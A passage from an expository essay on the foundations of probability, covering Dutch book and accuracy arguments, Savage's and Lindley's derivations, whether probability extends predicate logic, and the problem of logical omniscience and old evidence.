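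John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the theorem's converse in 1955: if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The theorem would be a poor reason to obey the axioms if agents who obeyed them could also face a guaranteed loss. When the prices obey the axioms, each bet has an expected gain of zero, and so does any finite set of bets. If a set lost money in every possible case, its expected gain would be negative.

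David Lewis extended the argument to conditionalization. Before the sky changed, the woman with the umbrella had credences of 0.2 in rain and 0.4 in clouds, and so 0.5 in rain given clouds. Suppose she plans to raise her credence in rain only to 0.3 if clouds come. A bookmaker who knows her plan sells her three tickets at prices she considers fair:

- £1 if clouds come and it rains, for 20 pence
- 50 pence if no clouds come, for 30 pence
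- 20 pence if clouds come, for 8 pence

She has spent 58 pence. If no clouds come, she gets back 50 pence and loses 8. If clouds come, she collects 20 pence on the third ticket and the bookmaker buys back the first at her new price of 30 pence, so she again gets back 50 pence and loses 8.

The betting argument for conditionalization is weaker than the one for the probability axioms. The bookmaker needs to know in advance how the agent plans to change her credences, so he cannot guarantee a loss for someone who changes them without a plan. Gallow considers such arguments invalid. One difficulty is that they assume the agent will learn exactly one of several mutually exclusive things. If two things she might learn can both be true, learning either one raises her credence that both are. A bookmaker can then buy a ticket from her beforehand that pays if both are true, and sell it back afterwards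 at a higher price, even though she conditionalizes.

### What is wrong with a sure loss

An incoherent agent may never meet a bookmaker, and if she does, she can refuse to bet. She could even profit from her incoherence. If someone buys both tickets from her for £1.20, she is certain to gain 20 pence. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a Czech book. He restores the asymmetry between coherent and incoherent agents by assuming that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. An agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would then sell the same two tickets for £1.20, since she thinks they are worth £1 together. She gets the same sure gain but never accepts the sure loss.

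Refusing the bets protects the agent's money but doesn't change her opinions. Ramsey seems to have thought that the opinions were the problem and that the bookmaker only exposes it. Together, the two tickets guarantee £1. Someone who values them at a total of £1.20 when considering them separately, but at £1 when considering them together, makes choices that depend on how the options are presented, which Ramsey said "would be absurd".

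Brian Hedden noticed that the standard argument assumes part of its conclusion. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in A is supposed to regard 60 pence as a fair price, but this depends on how she calculates it. If she multiplies the ticket's possible payments by her credences, she gets 0.6 × £1 + 0.6 × £0, or 60 pence. If she uses net gains instead, a price of 60 pence gives 0.6 × 40p − 0.6 × 60p = −12p, so the ticket looks like a bad buy, and the fair price is 50 pence. At that price nobody can make a Dutch book against her with these two tickets. So the standard argument assumes that she treats her credence in not-A as 0.4 when she works out what she might lose. But her two methods, which would agree if she were coherent, give different prices for the same ticket, and this is Ramsey's absurdity again.

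Adding up the prices of separate bets also causes problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a man with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus home. He may be willing to stake 2 dollars on either of two bets but not on both, because if he lost both he would have to walk. Nothing is wrong with his credences. The usual remedy is to measure the stakes in utility instead of money, but the argument then first requires a theory of utility.

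Another objection is that losing money is a practical problem, while the axioms are supposed to be a standard for belief. Christensen (1996) tried to separate the two by arguing that credences can justify regarding certain bets as fair, whether or not anyone places them. If someone's credences justify a set of bets that cannot all be fair, the credences are defective. But whether a bet is fair depends on what the bettor values, so the argument still relies on preferences. De Finetti's definition has lost favour for a related reason. Michael Titelbaum's chapter in *The Open Handbook of Formal Epistemology* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2019) treats betting as one of many things connected to a credence, along with emotions, memories and other beliefs.

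### Distance from the truth

The accuracy argument, which doesn't involve bets, starts from the idea that a credence is better the closer it is to the truth. The ideal credence is 1 in a true statement and 0 in a false one. A common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between each credence and its ideal value.

If A is true, an agent with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A has a penalty of (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. The penalty is the same if A is false, because the two terms only swap places. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in both cases. The agent can therefore know, without knowing anything about A, that 0.5 and 0.5 are closer to the truth.

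The reason is visible in a diagram with the credence in A on the horizontal axis and the credence in not-A on the vertical axis. The ideal point is (1, 0) if A is true and (0, 1) if A is false. The coherent pairs lie on the line between these points, because their credences add to 1. The pair (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line, and moving from there to the nearest point on it, (0.5, 0.5), brings the agent closer to both ends. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either end, 0.52, is the sum of the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to that end, 0.50, and the squared distance between the two pairs, 0.02.

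With more statements, the line becomes a solid figure in many dimensions, with a corner for each way the statements could jointly be true or false. De Finetti showed that the coherent credences are exactly the points of this figure. For any point outside the figure, the nearest point in it is closer to every corner than the outside point is. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, used a more general notion of distance to prove that the same result holds for a family of penalties besides the Brier score. Under any of these penalties, every incoherent set of credences does worse in every possible case than some coherent set, and no set does better than a coherent one in every case.

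The penalties in this family are all continuous and strictly proper. A penalty is strictly proper if an agent with a given credence always expects that credence to receive a lower penalty than any other. Someone with a credence of 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.2425 if she reports 0.65, so she has no reason to misreport her credence. If the penalty is plain distance instead of squared distance, she expects 0.48 from reporting 0.6 and 0.47 from reporting 0.65, and would do best to report 1. Whether the argument works depends on the choice of penalty. With plain distance, the incoherent credences (0.6, 0.6) and the coherent credences (0.5, 0.5) both have a penalty of exactly 1 whether A is true or false, so incoherence adds no penalty here.

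So the argument needs a reason to prefer strictly proper penalties. James Joyce, who revived de Finetti's idea in philosophy in 1998, later offered one. He argued that for any coherent set of credences, some evidence, such as information about the physical chances, would make that set the only rational response. If an agent with that evidence expected different credences to be more accurate under some measure, using that measure would undermine her only rational response. Hájek has criticized this argument and Richard Pettigrew has defended it. Joyce's premise favors coherent credences before the theorem has shown that they deserve it, but the premise is modest because it leaves open whether incoherent credences are ever rational too.

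Predd and colleagues also assume that the penalties for separate statements add up. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) reaches the same kind of result from much weaker conditions. Ben Levinstein has found a harder case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), in which how much accuracy matters depends on how things turn out. For example, an explorer might care more about the accuracy of her credence that there is a pit if there really is one. If the weight given to accuracy varies like this, the measure is no longer strictly proper and the argument fails.

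Even where the theorem applies, it can show that an agent's credences are faulty without showing how to correct them. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson imagine someone who knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Every pair of credences that is sure to have a lower, and so better, Brier score gives heads something other than 0.7. The sensible correction, 0.7 and 0.3, isn't among these pairs, because it scores 0.98 if the coin lands tails, against 0.65 for her present credences. She should adopt it anyway, because her evidence that heads has a 0.7 chance implies that tails has a 0.3 chance.

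The philosophers Hilary Greaves, Michael Caie and Catrin Campbell-Moore have studied cases in which an agent's credences affect the facts. Suppose a mind-reader controls whether A is true. If your credences are 0.8 in A and 0.1 in not-A, he makes A true, and your penalty is 0.05. For any other credences, he makes A false if your credence in A is above 0.5 and true otherwise. Every coherent pair then gets a penalty of at least 0.50. Joyce and Pettigrew accept that the accuracy argument doesn't apply in such cases. In a more ordinary case, a tightrope walker's confidence affects whether she falls. An embodied agent's beliefs are always part of the world they are about.

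Accuracy also supports planning to conditionalize. The woman's present credence in rain given clouds is 0.5. Judged by that credence, her plan to adopt 0.3 if clouds come has an expected squared error of 0.29, compared with 0.25 for a plan to adopt 0.5.

### Savage's derivation from preferences

The betting argument starts with prices, and the accuracy argument starts with credences. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage started with preferences alone and derived credences and utilities together. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already derived utilities from preferences, but they took objective probabilities as given, as *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains.

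His agent ranks acts, and an act is a list of what will happen in each possible state of the world. Leaving the umbrella at home, for example, leads to a soaking if it rains and a pleasant walk if it doesn't. We can find the agent's credences by offering her the same prize on different events. If she would rather win £100 if it rains than if a coin lands heads twice in a row, she considers rain more likely. By using longer series of tosses, we can measure her credence as precisely as we like. Once we know her credences, we can infer her utilities from her choices among gambles. If she will accept up to a 25% risk of a soaking to avoid carrying the umbrella, but no more, then carrying it is a quarter as bad for her as a soaking.

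For this to work, her preferences must satisfy Savage's axioms. The main ones require that:

- she can compare any two acts, and if she prefers f to g and g to h, she prefers f to h;
- if two acts have the same result whenever some event fails to happen, that shared result makes no difference to which she prefers (the sure-thing principle);
- her ranking of results doesn't depend on the state in which she gets them;
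- which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize;
- the states can be divided so finely that changing what an act leads to in any one part never reverses a strict preference.

Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy his axioms always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The agent's preferences determine a single probability distribution, and they determine the utilities except for the choice of zero and unit.

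Completeness, the requirement that she can compare any two acts, is the least plausible of these. She may have no preference between winning £100 if it rains in Lima next 3 March and winning £100 if it snows in Oslo that day. Raising one prize to £101 may still not give her a preference, though it would if she thought the two events exactly equally likely. An agent like this could have a range of credences instead of a single number. Daniel Ellsberg showed that many people also violate the sure-thing principle when they bet on balls of unknown colour.

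The axiom about dividing the states is a different sort of requirement. A contributor to a forum discussion, *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability*, points out that it describes the world, so it would be bizarre to tell an agent she ought to satisfy it. One can reply that adding an imaginary coin to her world does no harm, much as Van Horn added new symbols to his logic. Savage also needs acts that produce the same result in every state, such as an act that leaves the agent soaked even when the sky is clear. Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, object to some of his extra assumptions and have shown that two such acts are enough.

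An agent can satisfy every axiom without having probabilities in her head. If the robot that stores cubes takes their cube roots whenever it makes a decision, it will choose exactly as the woman does. Savage's theorem establishes only how such an agent acts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledges, the theorem doesn't exclude other descriptions of the same preferences, though expected utility may be the best explanation of them.

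### Lindley and the inevitability of probability

The statistician Dennis Lindley thought that these results together left no alternative to probability. He spoke of "the inevitability of probability" in a lecture (Lindley, 1990) and set out the full argument in *The philosophy of statistics* (Lindley, 2000). He begins by proposing an urn as a standard for measuring uncertainty, just as we measure length by comparison with a standard. If rain seems to you exactly as uncertain as drawing a red ball from an urn with 100 balls, 30 of them red, your uncertainty about rain is 0.3.

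The rules of probability then follow from counting balls. If 30 of the 100 balls are red and 20 are blue, the uncertainty of drawing a red or blue ball is 0.3 + 0.2, which is the addition rule. If 12 of the red balls have spots, the uncertainty of drawing a spotted red ball is 12/100, which equals 30/100 × 12/30, and this is the product rule. For readers who find this too quick, Lindley adds that the same rules follow from avoiding Dutch books, from minimizing penalty scores, and from Ramsey's and Savage's assumptions about decisions. He concludes that methods based on maxima and minima, such as fuzzy logic and possibility theory, "are out".

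He supports the assumptions by asking whether you would feel foolish if someone caught you breaking them. Suppose you think the next person through a door is more likely to be a non-white woman than a non-white man, and more likely to be a white woman than a white man. You would feel foolish if you then said the person was more likely to be a man than a woman.

Agreement among several arguments is impressive only if they could have disagreed. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) proved in *Dominating countably many forecasts* that, for a large class of penalties, the scoring test and the betting test pass exactly the same forecasts. Lindley's arguments also all assume that one number captures an agent's uncertainty about a statement, whether that number is a proportion of balls, a price, a reported forecast or derived from a complete set of preferences. Someone who rejects that assumption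 can reject all of them. Lindley admits that some writers have examined the axioms carefully and found objections, and he calls Peter Walley's 1991 book a fine critique.

His answer to people who can't find the right urn is that not knowing how to measure the distance to the moon is no reason to doubt that there is one. But the moon is at some distance whether or not anyone measures it, whereas a person who has never thought about snow in Oslo may have no definite opinion to measure. Shafer (1987) raised the practical side of this objection in *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, published in the same issue of *Statistical Science* as Lindley's 1987 challenge. He observed that most applications lack some of the inputs that a Bayesian analysis needs.

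Lindley's case for the exclusive claim is therefore strong against anyone who combines single numbers in some other way, but much weaker against someone who declines to give a single number.

### Bets on arithmetic

All these arguments assume that an agent is certain of everything that follows from what they already believe. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, illustrates this assumption with an offer of £100 if you can name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic you already believe, so the axioms require you to be certain of it even though you are not.

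If you price a £1 ticket on "181 × 457 = 82,717" at 50 pence, a bookmaker with a calculator can buy it and be sure of collecting the £1. Your credence of 0.5 also has an inaccuracy penalty of 0.25, while a credence of 1 has a penalty of 0 in every possible case. Savage's agent would already have claimed the £100. But 0.5 may be a reasonable response to what you have worked out so far. If you were forced to post odds, you might do better to guess 0 or 1, because any price in between exposes you to a sure loss that a lucky guess would avoid, but your odds would then be a worse guide to what you think.

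Some philosophers answer that coherence is an ideal that people can approach without reaching. Pettigrew suggests counting a loss as sure only if it occurs in every case that the agent cannot rule out. A person who hasn't done the multiplication then doesn't face a sure loss, and the arguments require her credences to fit only the logical relations she can see. This standard is much easier to meet, and theories of logical uncertainty try to make it precise.

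### Whether every action is a bet

Ramsey compared going to the station to betting that a train will run. The comparison weakens the advice to refuse the bookmaker's bets, because an embodied agent can't avoid risks such as the weather. A woman leaving home either takes an umbrella or doesn't, and either choice may turn out badly.

A Dutch book can arise without a bookmaker. A market trader might have credences of 0.6 in rain tomorrow and 0.6 in no rain. Two suppliers, who know nothing about her credences and mean her no harm, each offer her stock for £60. One sells umbrellas that will bring in £100 if it rains, and the other sells ice cream that will bring in £100 if it doesn't. She buys both, spending £120 and taking £100 whatever the weather.

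Still, most actions are unlike the bets in the theorems, which assume an agent who will take either side of a bet on any statement, at stakes whose values add up. A robot with enough charge for one trip, like the man with the bus fare, can sensibly risk half its battery on either of two errands, but not on both. The value of some stakes also depends on the event being bet on. Lindley's example is a £10,000 prize for correctly predicting a nearby nuclear explosion, which is worth little to someone fleeing the radiation. Similarly, a ticket that pays the cave explorer if she falls into a pit is worth nothing to her, however likely she thinks the fall is.

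Checking for incoherence also takes effort. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that an agent can maximize expected utility without calculating it, and that when the calculation takes much time or effort, acting at once often has higher expected utility. Habits and simple rules can therefore be good ways to follow the theory. The trader should compare her two orders, since £20 is at stake every market day and the check takes a moment. A delivery robot that gives slightly inconsistent probabilities to a blocked corridor and a clear one may never face a decision in which the difference matters. Searching its whole memory for such conflicts could use up the time it needs to steer.

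## Whether probability extends predicate logic

Cox's theorem and the arguments from betting and accuracy deal with whole statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". A delivery robot in a locked building must also reason about statements such as "every door has a key that opens it", whose logic depends on their internal structure.

### Chapman's argument

In his essay on Meaningness, David Chapman places Aristotle's logic between propositional and predicate logic. It can describe the properties of one object at a time, as in "all men are mortal". Unlike predicate logic, it doesn't allow one "all" or "some" inside another, so it can't describe relations among several objects. Chapman accepts that probability theory can informally extend Aristotle's logic, but denies that it can extend predicate logic.

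His example of the informal extension is P(boojum | snark) = 0.4, where snarks and boojums are Lewis Carroll's monsters. Readers understand that both words apply to the same creature, but the formula doesn't specify this, so someone who sees that Carlotta is a snark might conclude that Edward has a 0.4 probability of being a boojum. Formulas that involve several objects can be misread in more ways. In P(grue | cave) = 0.7, the grue (a monster that eats explorers) and the cave are different things, and the reader has to add that the grue is near a person who is in the cave.

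Chapman's main example is the law that every vertebrate has exactly one father. In predicate logic it becomes: for every x, if x is a vertebrate, then there is some y such that y is x's father and, for every z, if z is x's father, then z is y. The "some" is inside one "every" and contains another. In probability theory, the whole law is a single letter. Chapman supposes that DNA tests make it 0.99 probable that Arthur is Edward's father and 0.99 probable that Harold is, with only a 0.01 probability that Arthur and Harold are the same individual. These results should reduce confidence in the law, and Chapman asks how. He thinks that reasoning from specific cases to general laws is outside the scope of probability theory. (He later learned that the law is false anyway, because Tremblay's salamander is an all-female species.)

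Chapman attributes Jaynes's view that probability theory extends logic in general to a misunderstanding of the word "Aristotelian". Logicians have extended Aristotle's logic in two ways, by adding truth values besides true and false and by allowing quantifiers ("all" and "some") to be nested. Chapman thinks that when critics told Jaynes that probability extends only Aristotelian logic, Jaynes assumed they were recommending extra truth values, which he rightly saw no use for. Cox didn't make Jaynes's mistake, and said explicitly that his theorem concerned propositional logic.

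### Two replies

Blais answered Chapman in a blog post, *Probability Does Extend Logic*. He points out that Jaynes makes every probability conditional on background information, which can specify which creature or cave a formula is about. In the fathers example, he would treat the laws as competing models and compare them using the data.

Chapman is wrong that reasoning about evidence against the one-father law is outside the scope of probability theory. Suppose the rival to the law is that one vertebrate in a thousand has two fathers, that this rival has a prior probability of 0.01, and that laboratory errors produce a false two-father result once in ten thousand tests. A two-father result is then about 11 times as probable under the rival as under the law, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of the rival from 0.01 to 0.10.

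But the models Blais proposes are "every vertebrate has only one father" and "every vertebrate has either one or two fathers". Taken literally, the first implies the second, so it can never be more probable than the second, whatever the data. One has to examine the internal structure of the statements to notice this, which is Chapman's point.

Reasoning from Chapman's own numbers also requires both theories. If Arthur and Harold are both fathers of Edward, and Arthur isn't Harold, then Edward has two fathers. Each of the three premises has an uncertainty of 0.01, so by the uncertainty-sum theorem the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.97. If Edward is certainly a vertebrate, the one-father law has a probability of at most 0.03. The bound comes from probability theory, but showing that the argument is valid requires predicate logic.

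Van Horn replied to Chapman in July 2017 on his website, Bayesium Analytics. He agreed that probability theory does not extend predicate logic, and said he had thought this too obvious to mention. He wrote that Jaynes was not versed in mathematical logic and so failed to identify which logic he was extending. Van Horn still defends the rest of Jaynes's view. He sees predicate logic as a tool for building mathematical models of the world and working out their properties, and probability as a measure of how plausible each model is.

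### Probabilities for "all" and "some"

Haim Gaifman published a way to give probabilities to sentences with quantifiers in 1964, and Dana Scott and Peter Krauss developed it further in 1966. The method assigns probabilities to structures, each of which specifies which objects exist and which properties and relations they have. The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the structures in which it is true.

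Suppose the delivery robot has two keys, A and B, and faces two doors, 1 and 2. Each key either opens a given door or doesn't, so the four key-door pairs allow 2⁴ = 16 structures. If the robot has no other information, it might give each structure a probability of 1/16.

"Some key opens every door" is true in seven of the 16 structures. Key A opens both doors in four of them, key B does in four, and one structure belongs to both groups. "Every door has a key that opens it" is true in nine structures, the same seven and two in which each key opens a different door. If all the structures are equally probable, the sentences have probabilities 7/16 and 9/16. Whatever probabilities the structures have, the second sentence is at least as probable as the first, because the first implies it.

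Now suppose the robot finds that key A opens door 1. Eight structures remain. In five of them, some key opens every door, and in six, every door has a key. One specific observation has therefore raised the robot's credences in two general statements, from 0.44 to 0.63 for the first and from 0.56 to 0.75 for the second.

Propositional logic is enough when the list of objects is known and finite. If there are two keys, A and B, and two doors, "every door has a key that opens it" is equivalent to "A or B opens door 1, and A or B opens door 2", and Cox's theorem applies to that. But a robot that finds a third door needs a new translation. With ten keys and ten doors, there are already 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible combinations of which keys open which doors.

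With infinitely many objects, no finite sentence can list all the cases, so Gaifman's theory adds a rule, now known as the Gaifman condition. Under this rule, the probability that everything has some property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n objects all have it. The probability that something has the property is the limit of the probability that at least one of the first n does. The rule is natural if the language has a name for every object. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that the rule follows from the other axioms if all the structures share one countable set of named objects. If some objects might have no name, the rule is an additional assumption.

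### "90% of birds fly"

Assigning a probability to every sentence still does not provide a convenient way to express statistics. Bacchus (2013), in *On Probability Distributions Over Possible Worlds*, which first appeared in 1988, considers the statement "more than 90% of all birds fly". Giving "all birds fly" a probability above 0.9 does not express this statement, because anyone who is sure that at least one flightless bird exists must give "all birds fly" a probability of 0, even if nearly every bird flies.

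Cheeseman had suggested a different formula: for every x, the probability that x flies, given that x is a bird, is above 0.9. Bacchus objects that any known exception makes this false. If you know that a certain bird can't fly, your probability that it flies, given that it is a bird, is near 0, but the formula requires it to be above 0.9. If the probabilities are credences, the same objection applies to Chapman's more careful version of his snark formula, "for every x, P(x is a boojum | x is a snark) = 0.4", which fails as soon as someone meets a snark that is plainly not a boojum.

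Similar trouble arises for rules of thumb such as "birds fly" and "penguins don't fly". Hector Geffner and Judea Pearl proposed reading such rules as conditional probabilities close to 1 for every individual. Bacchus shows that an agent who accepts both rules, and knows that penguins are birds, can't be much more than half sure that any named individual is a penguin. He also concludes that she can't be confident that penguins exist, but this doesn't follow. As in the lottery paradox, she could be certain that exactly one of a thousand birds is a penguin without knowing which.

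"90% of birds fly" states the proportion of birds that fly, and its truth doesn't depend on what anyone believes. "This bird flies with probability 0.9" expresses someone's credence about one bird. Halpern's *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability* represents proportions by putting probabilities on objects, such as the probability that a randomly chosen bird flies, and credences by putting probabilities on possible worlds. It also shows that one logic can include both.

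The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates possible worlds with a vase that holds four black marbles, four white ones and a ninth that is equally likely to be black or white. In one possible world, 5/9 of the marbles are black, and in the other 4/9 are. The credence that the ninth marble is black is 1/2, although neither world has equal numbers of black and white marbles. The credence that 5/9 of the marbles are black is also 1/2.

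This distinction helps explain a formula that puzzles Chapman, in which one probability is inside another. After seeing that Edward is both a snark and a boojum, someone is 0.8 confident that the probability of a snark being a boojum is 0.4. Chapman asks what this would mean for a particular snark, and what happens in the other 0.2 of cases. If the inner number is a proportion and the outer one a credence, the answer is an average. Suppose she assigns her remaining 0.2 credence to a proportion of 0.9. Her credence that a new snark is a boojum, if she knows nothing else about it, should then be 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5. Halpern's logic defines what such mixtures mean, so Chapman was too pessimistic in writing that, in general, no one yet knew how they work, though the claim is fairer when applied to proofs.

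### Laws about infinitely many things

Suppose a biologist thinks that each raven has a 1/2 probability of being black, independently of the others. Her probability that three ravens are all black is 1/8, and for ten ravens it is about 0.001. By the Gaifman condition, her probability that all ravens in an infinite series are black is the limit of these values, which is 0. Conditionalization can't raise a prior of 0, so she would remain certain that some raven is not black, however many black ones she saw, as *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) points out.

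She could predict the next raven better and still have this problem. Suppose she thinks every proportion of black ravens from 0 to 1 is equally likely, as Laplace did in similar cases. Her probability that the first n ravens are all black is then 1/(n + 1). After 98 black ravens, she is 99% sure that the next will be black. But 1/(n + 1) also falls towards 0 as n grows, so "all ravens are black" still has a prior of 0.

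She can solve this by giving the law itself some probability at the start. Suppose she gives "all ravens are black" a prior of 0.01 and the hypothesis of independent colours the other 0.99. Ten black ravens are 1,024 times as probable under the law as under independence, so seeing them raises the law's probability to about 0.91. A single white raven would reduce it to 0. If she gives the other 0.99 to Laplace's hypothesis instead, it takes 98 black ravens to raise the law's probability to 1/2, because under that hypothesis each black raven also makes the next one more likely to be black.

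The general result has a short proof. A law implies all its instances, so

P(law | first n instances) = P(law) / P(first n instances).

Under the Gaifman condition, the denominator falls towards P(law) as n grows, so the ratio approaches 1 if P(law) is above 0. Hutter and colleagues prove that some priors give this result for every universal law that could be true in a world where, roughly speaking, the language can name whatever is needed to tell things apart. They found no simple way to build such a prior from statements about individual ravens alone. Even an agent that only wants to predict the next raven should consider sentences with "all" when it sets its prior.

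### What computers cannot do with the full theory

In ordinary predicate logic, no algorithm can decide for every sentence whether it is valid, meaning true in every structure. But a program can list all the valid sentences, since each has a proof. No program can do this for the full logics of probability. Halpern shows that, in general, they have no complete set of axioms.

Recognizing valid sentences in Halpern's logics is this difficult even with very little vocabulary. In *On the complexity of first-order logics of probability*, Speranski and Grefenshtein (2026) report that one relation between two objects is enough when probabilities are on objects, and one property is enough when they are on possible worlds. If the objects and worlds are at most countable, the task is as hard as deciding the truth of every statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Without that restriction,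 it is harder still. They also prove that the difficulty remains in small parts of these logics where one can't add or multiply probabilities. An algorithm can decide which sentences are valid in some restricted languages, such as those that have probabilities on objects and only properties, with no relations or equality.

Sentences can still have probabilities despite these limits on automatic proof, but Mercier and colleagues show that the probabilities can also be impossible to compute. If a language includes arithmetic and every theorem must have probability 1, no program can compute the probabilities of all its sentences. At best, a program can produce estimates that converge to the right values, without indicating how close they are. Even that is impossible under the Gaifman condition. Every true statement of arithmetic then has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0, so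 computing the probabilities would mean deciding every question in arithmetic.

### Probabilistic programs

Practical systems restrict the language or accept approximate answers. Stuart Russell has long argued for unifying logic and probability in AI. One way to unify them is to write a program that makes random choices, so that each run generates one structure.

For Chapman's example, a program could loop over all the animals in a colony, randomly assign one or two fathers to each, and then generate DNA results with occasional laboratory errors. The loop implements "for every". To learn from Edward's test, one could run the program many times and keep only the runs that produce his actual result. The fraction of these runs in which every animal has one father estimates the probability that the law holds for that colony, given that result. Practical systems estimate the same probability with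 faster methods.

In 2005, Russell and his students introduced BLOG, a language that also allows uncertainty about how many objects exist and whether two names refer to the same one, as with Arthur and Harold. He and his colleagues applied this approach to monitoring nuclear tests. Seismic stations around the world record signals, and the software has to infer how many earthquakes or explosions produced them and which signals came from the same event. A fixed list of statements would be awkward here because nobody knows in advance how many events there were.

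By 2025, statisticians routinely used probabilistic programming languages such as Stan and PyMC, mostly for models with a fixed set of unknown quantities. Such models use only a small part of what predicate logic can express. Stan, for example, does not accept unknown whole numbers as parameters, so users have to rewrite the model to sum over their possible values. The general theory is less mature. Hutter and colleagues call their own example of a reasoning agent fictitious, because many of its operations cannot be computed. Mercier and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that there was still no fully satisfying framework for computable priors over languages that include arithmetic.

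### Which theory contains the other

Chapman notes that one can write the axioms of probability in predicate logic and prove everything in probability theory from them. Bacchus similarly notes that predicate logic can express set theory, and therefore enough mathematics to state statistical claims such as "more than 90% of birds fly", though not efficiently.

However, each theory can represent the other without replacing it. A robot that proves "P(rain) = 0.5" from such axioms has only a full belief about a number, and it still needs a rule for adopting this number as its credence in rain and using it to choose what to do. A robot with a credence in "every door has a key that opens it" needs predicate logic to know which structures make the sentence true.

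The claim that probability extends logic is well supported for propositional logic, but it therefore holds for predicate logic only with structure that predicate logic itself supplies. Jaynes's defenders can fairly reply that the axioms of probability already take the notions of logical truth and incompatibility from propositional logic, and that the same axioms work when predicate logic supplies those notions instead. They can also apply Cox's theorem to sentences without quantifiers and use the Gaifman condition to determine the probabilities of all the others. But Cox's theorem doesn't justify that condition, which relies on every object having a name, and a robot in an unfamiliar building can't assume that it has a name for every door.

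## Uncertainty about what follows from what one already believes

A robot that has no name for a door can go and look for the door. Looking won't tell it whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, but it can in principle work that out by calculation alone, because the answer follows from ordinary arithmetic. Until it does the calculation, it is like a chess player who sees the whole board but can't tell whether she has a forced win.

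*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses that digit of π to show why the axioms of probability rule out such uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, the axioms of arithmetic imply that it is, so an agent who is certain of those axioms must also be certain that the digit is a 7. The same is true of every other digit of π.

### A bet on a distant digit

Savage, who derived credences from preferences, recognized that his theory had this consequence. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012; first published in 1967) begins with the complaint that anyone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

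Suppose someone offers you, for 5 pence, a ticket that pays £1 if the digit is a 7. You could work the digit out, but it would take an afternoon that you value at £20. With a credence of 0.1, you expect to gain 5 pence by buying the ticket without calculating. If you did the calculation first and bought only a winning ticket, you would expect to gain 0.1 × 95p = 9.5p, so the afternoon's work would be worth 4.5 pence. Now suppose the ticket costs £500 and pays £10,000. Your expected gain is £500 if you buy it without calculating and £950 if you calculate first. The £450 difference exceeds the £20 value of your afternoon, so the calculation is worth doing.

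Both decisions are sensible, but they rely on assigning a credence of 0.1 to a statement for which the axioms allow only 0 or 1. An agent who obeyed the axioms would never have a reason to calculate anything, because it would already be certain of the result.

### Weaker axioms

The statistician I. J. Good noticed the problem in 1950 and proposed weaker requirements for reasoners with limited powers. Hacking's version replaces logical possibility with what is possible as far as the agent knows. She has to give a logical truth a credence of 1 only if she knows it is a logical truth, and she has to add her credences in A and B to get her credence in "A or B" only if she knows they can't both be true. Someone who knows that a digit has exactly one of ten values can then give each value a credence of 0.1.

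Hacking's rules permit too many assignments of credence. An agent could give 0.91 to an unknown digit being a 9 and 0.01 to each of the other nine values, for no reason, and the ten credences would still add up to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues object that proposals like this, which weaken the probability axioms, don't settle what credence to have before anyone has found a proof. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, they were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs are only two apart. The weaker axioms allow that increase but don't determine how large it should be.

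Gaifman, who had shown how to give probabilities to sentences with "all" and "some", suggested in 2004 that an agent's credences need to be coherent only within a limited set of sentences, the ones she is working with at the time. Suppose she wonders whether 9,999,991 is prime. About 6% of numbers that size are, so her credence might start there. If she also considers whether it is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, she can quickly see that it isn't, and her credence should rise to about 23%. Checking more divisors would enlarge the set and change her credence again. This describes fairly well how people handle hard calculations. The proposal still needs a rule for moving from one set to a larger one, since considering more sentences may show that her earlier credences were wrong.

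### The problem of old evidence

Logical omniscience also causes trouble in the natural sciences. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In November 1915 Einstein found that general relativity gives the right figure, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. But by then the fact about Mercury, E, was already known and had a credence of 1. If P(E) is 1, then P(E | T) is also 1 for any theory T with nonzero probability, and Bayes' rule gives P(T | E) = P(T), so the evidence can't raise the theory's probability. Clark Glymour made this objection to Bayesian accounts of science in 1980, and philosophers call it the problem of old evidence.

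Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), answered that Einstein learned in November 1915 that his theory implied E. Garber treats "T implies E" as a separate statement with its own credence. His agent knows all of propositional logic, but sees this statement as a single unit whose truth she may not know. The main constraint is that if T is true and T implies E, then E is true. She can then conditionalize on "T implies E" as on any other discovery.

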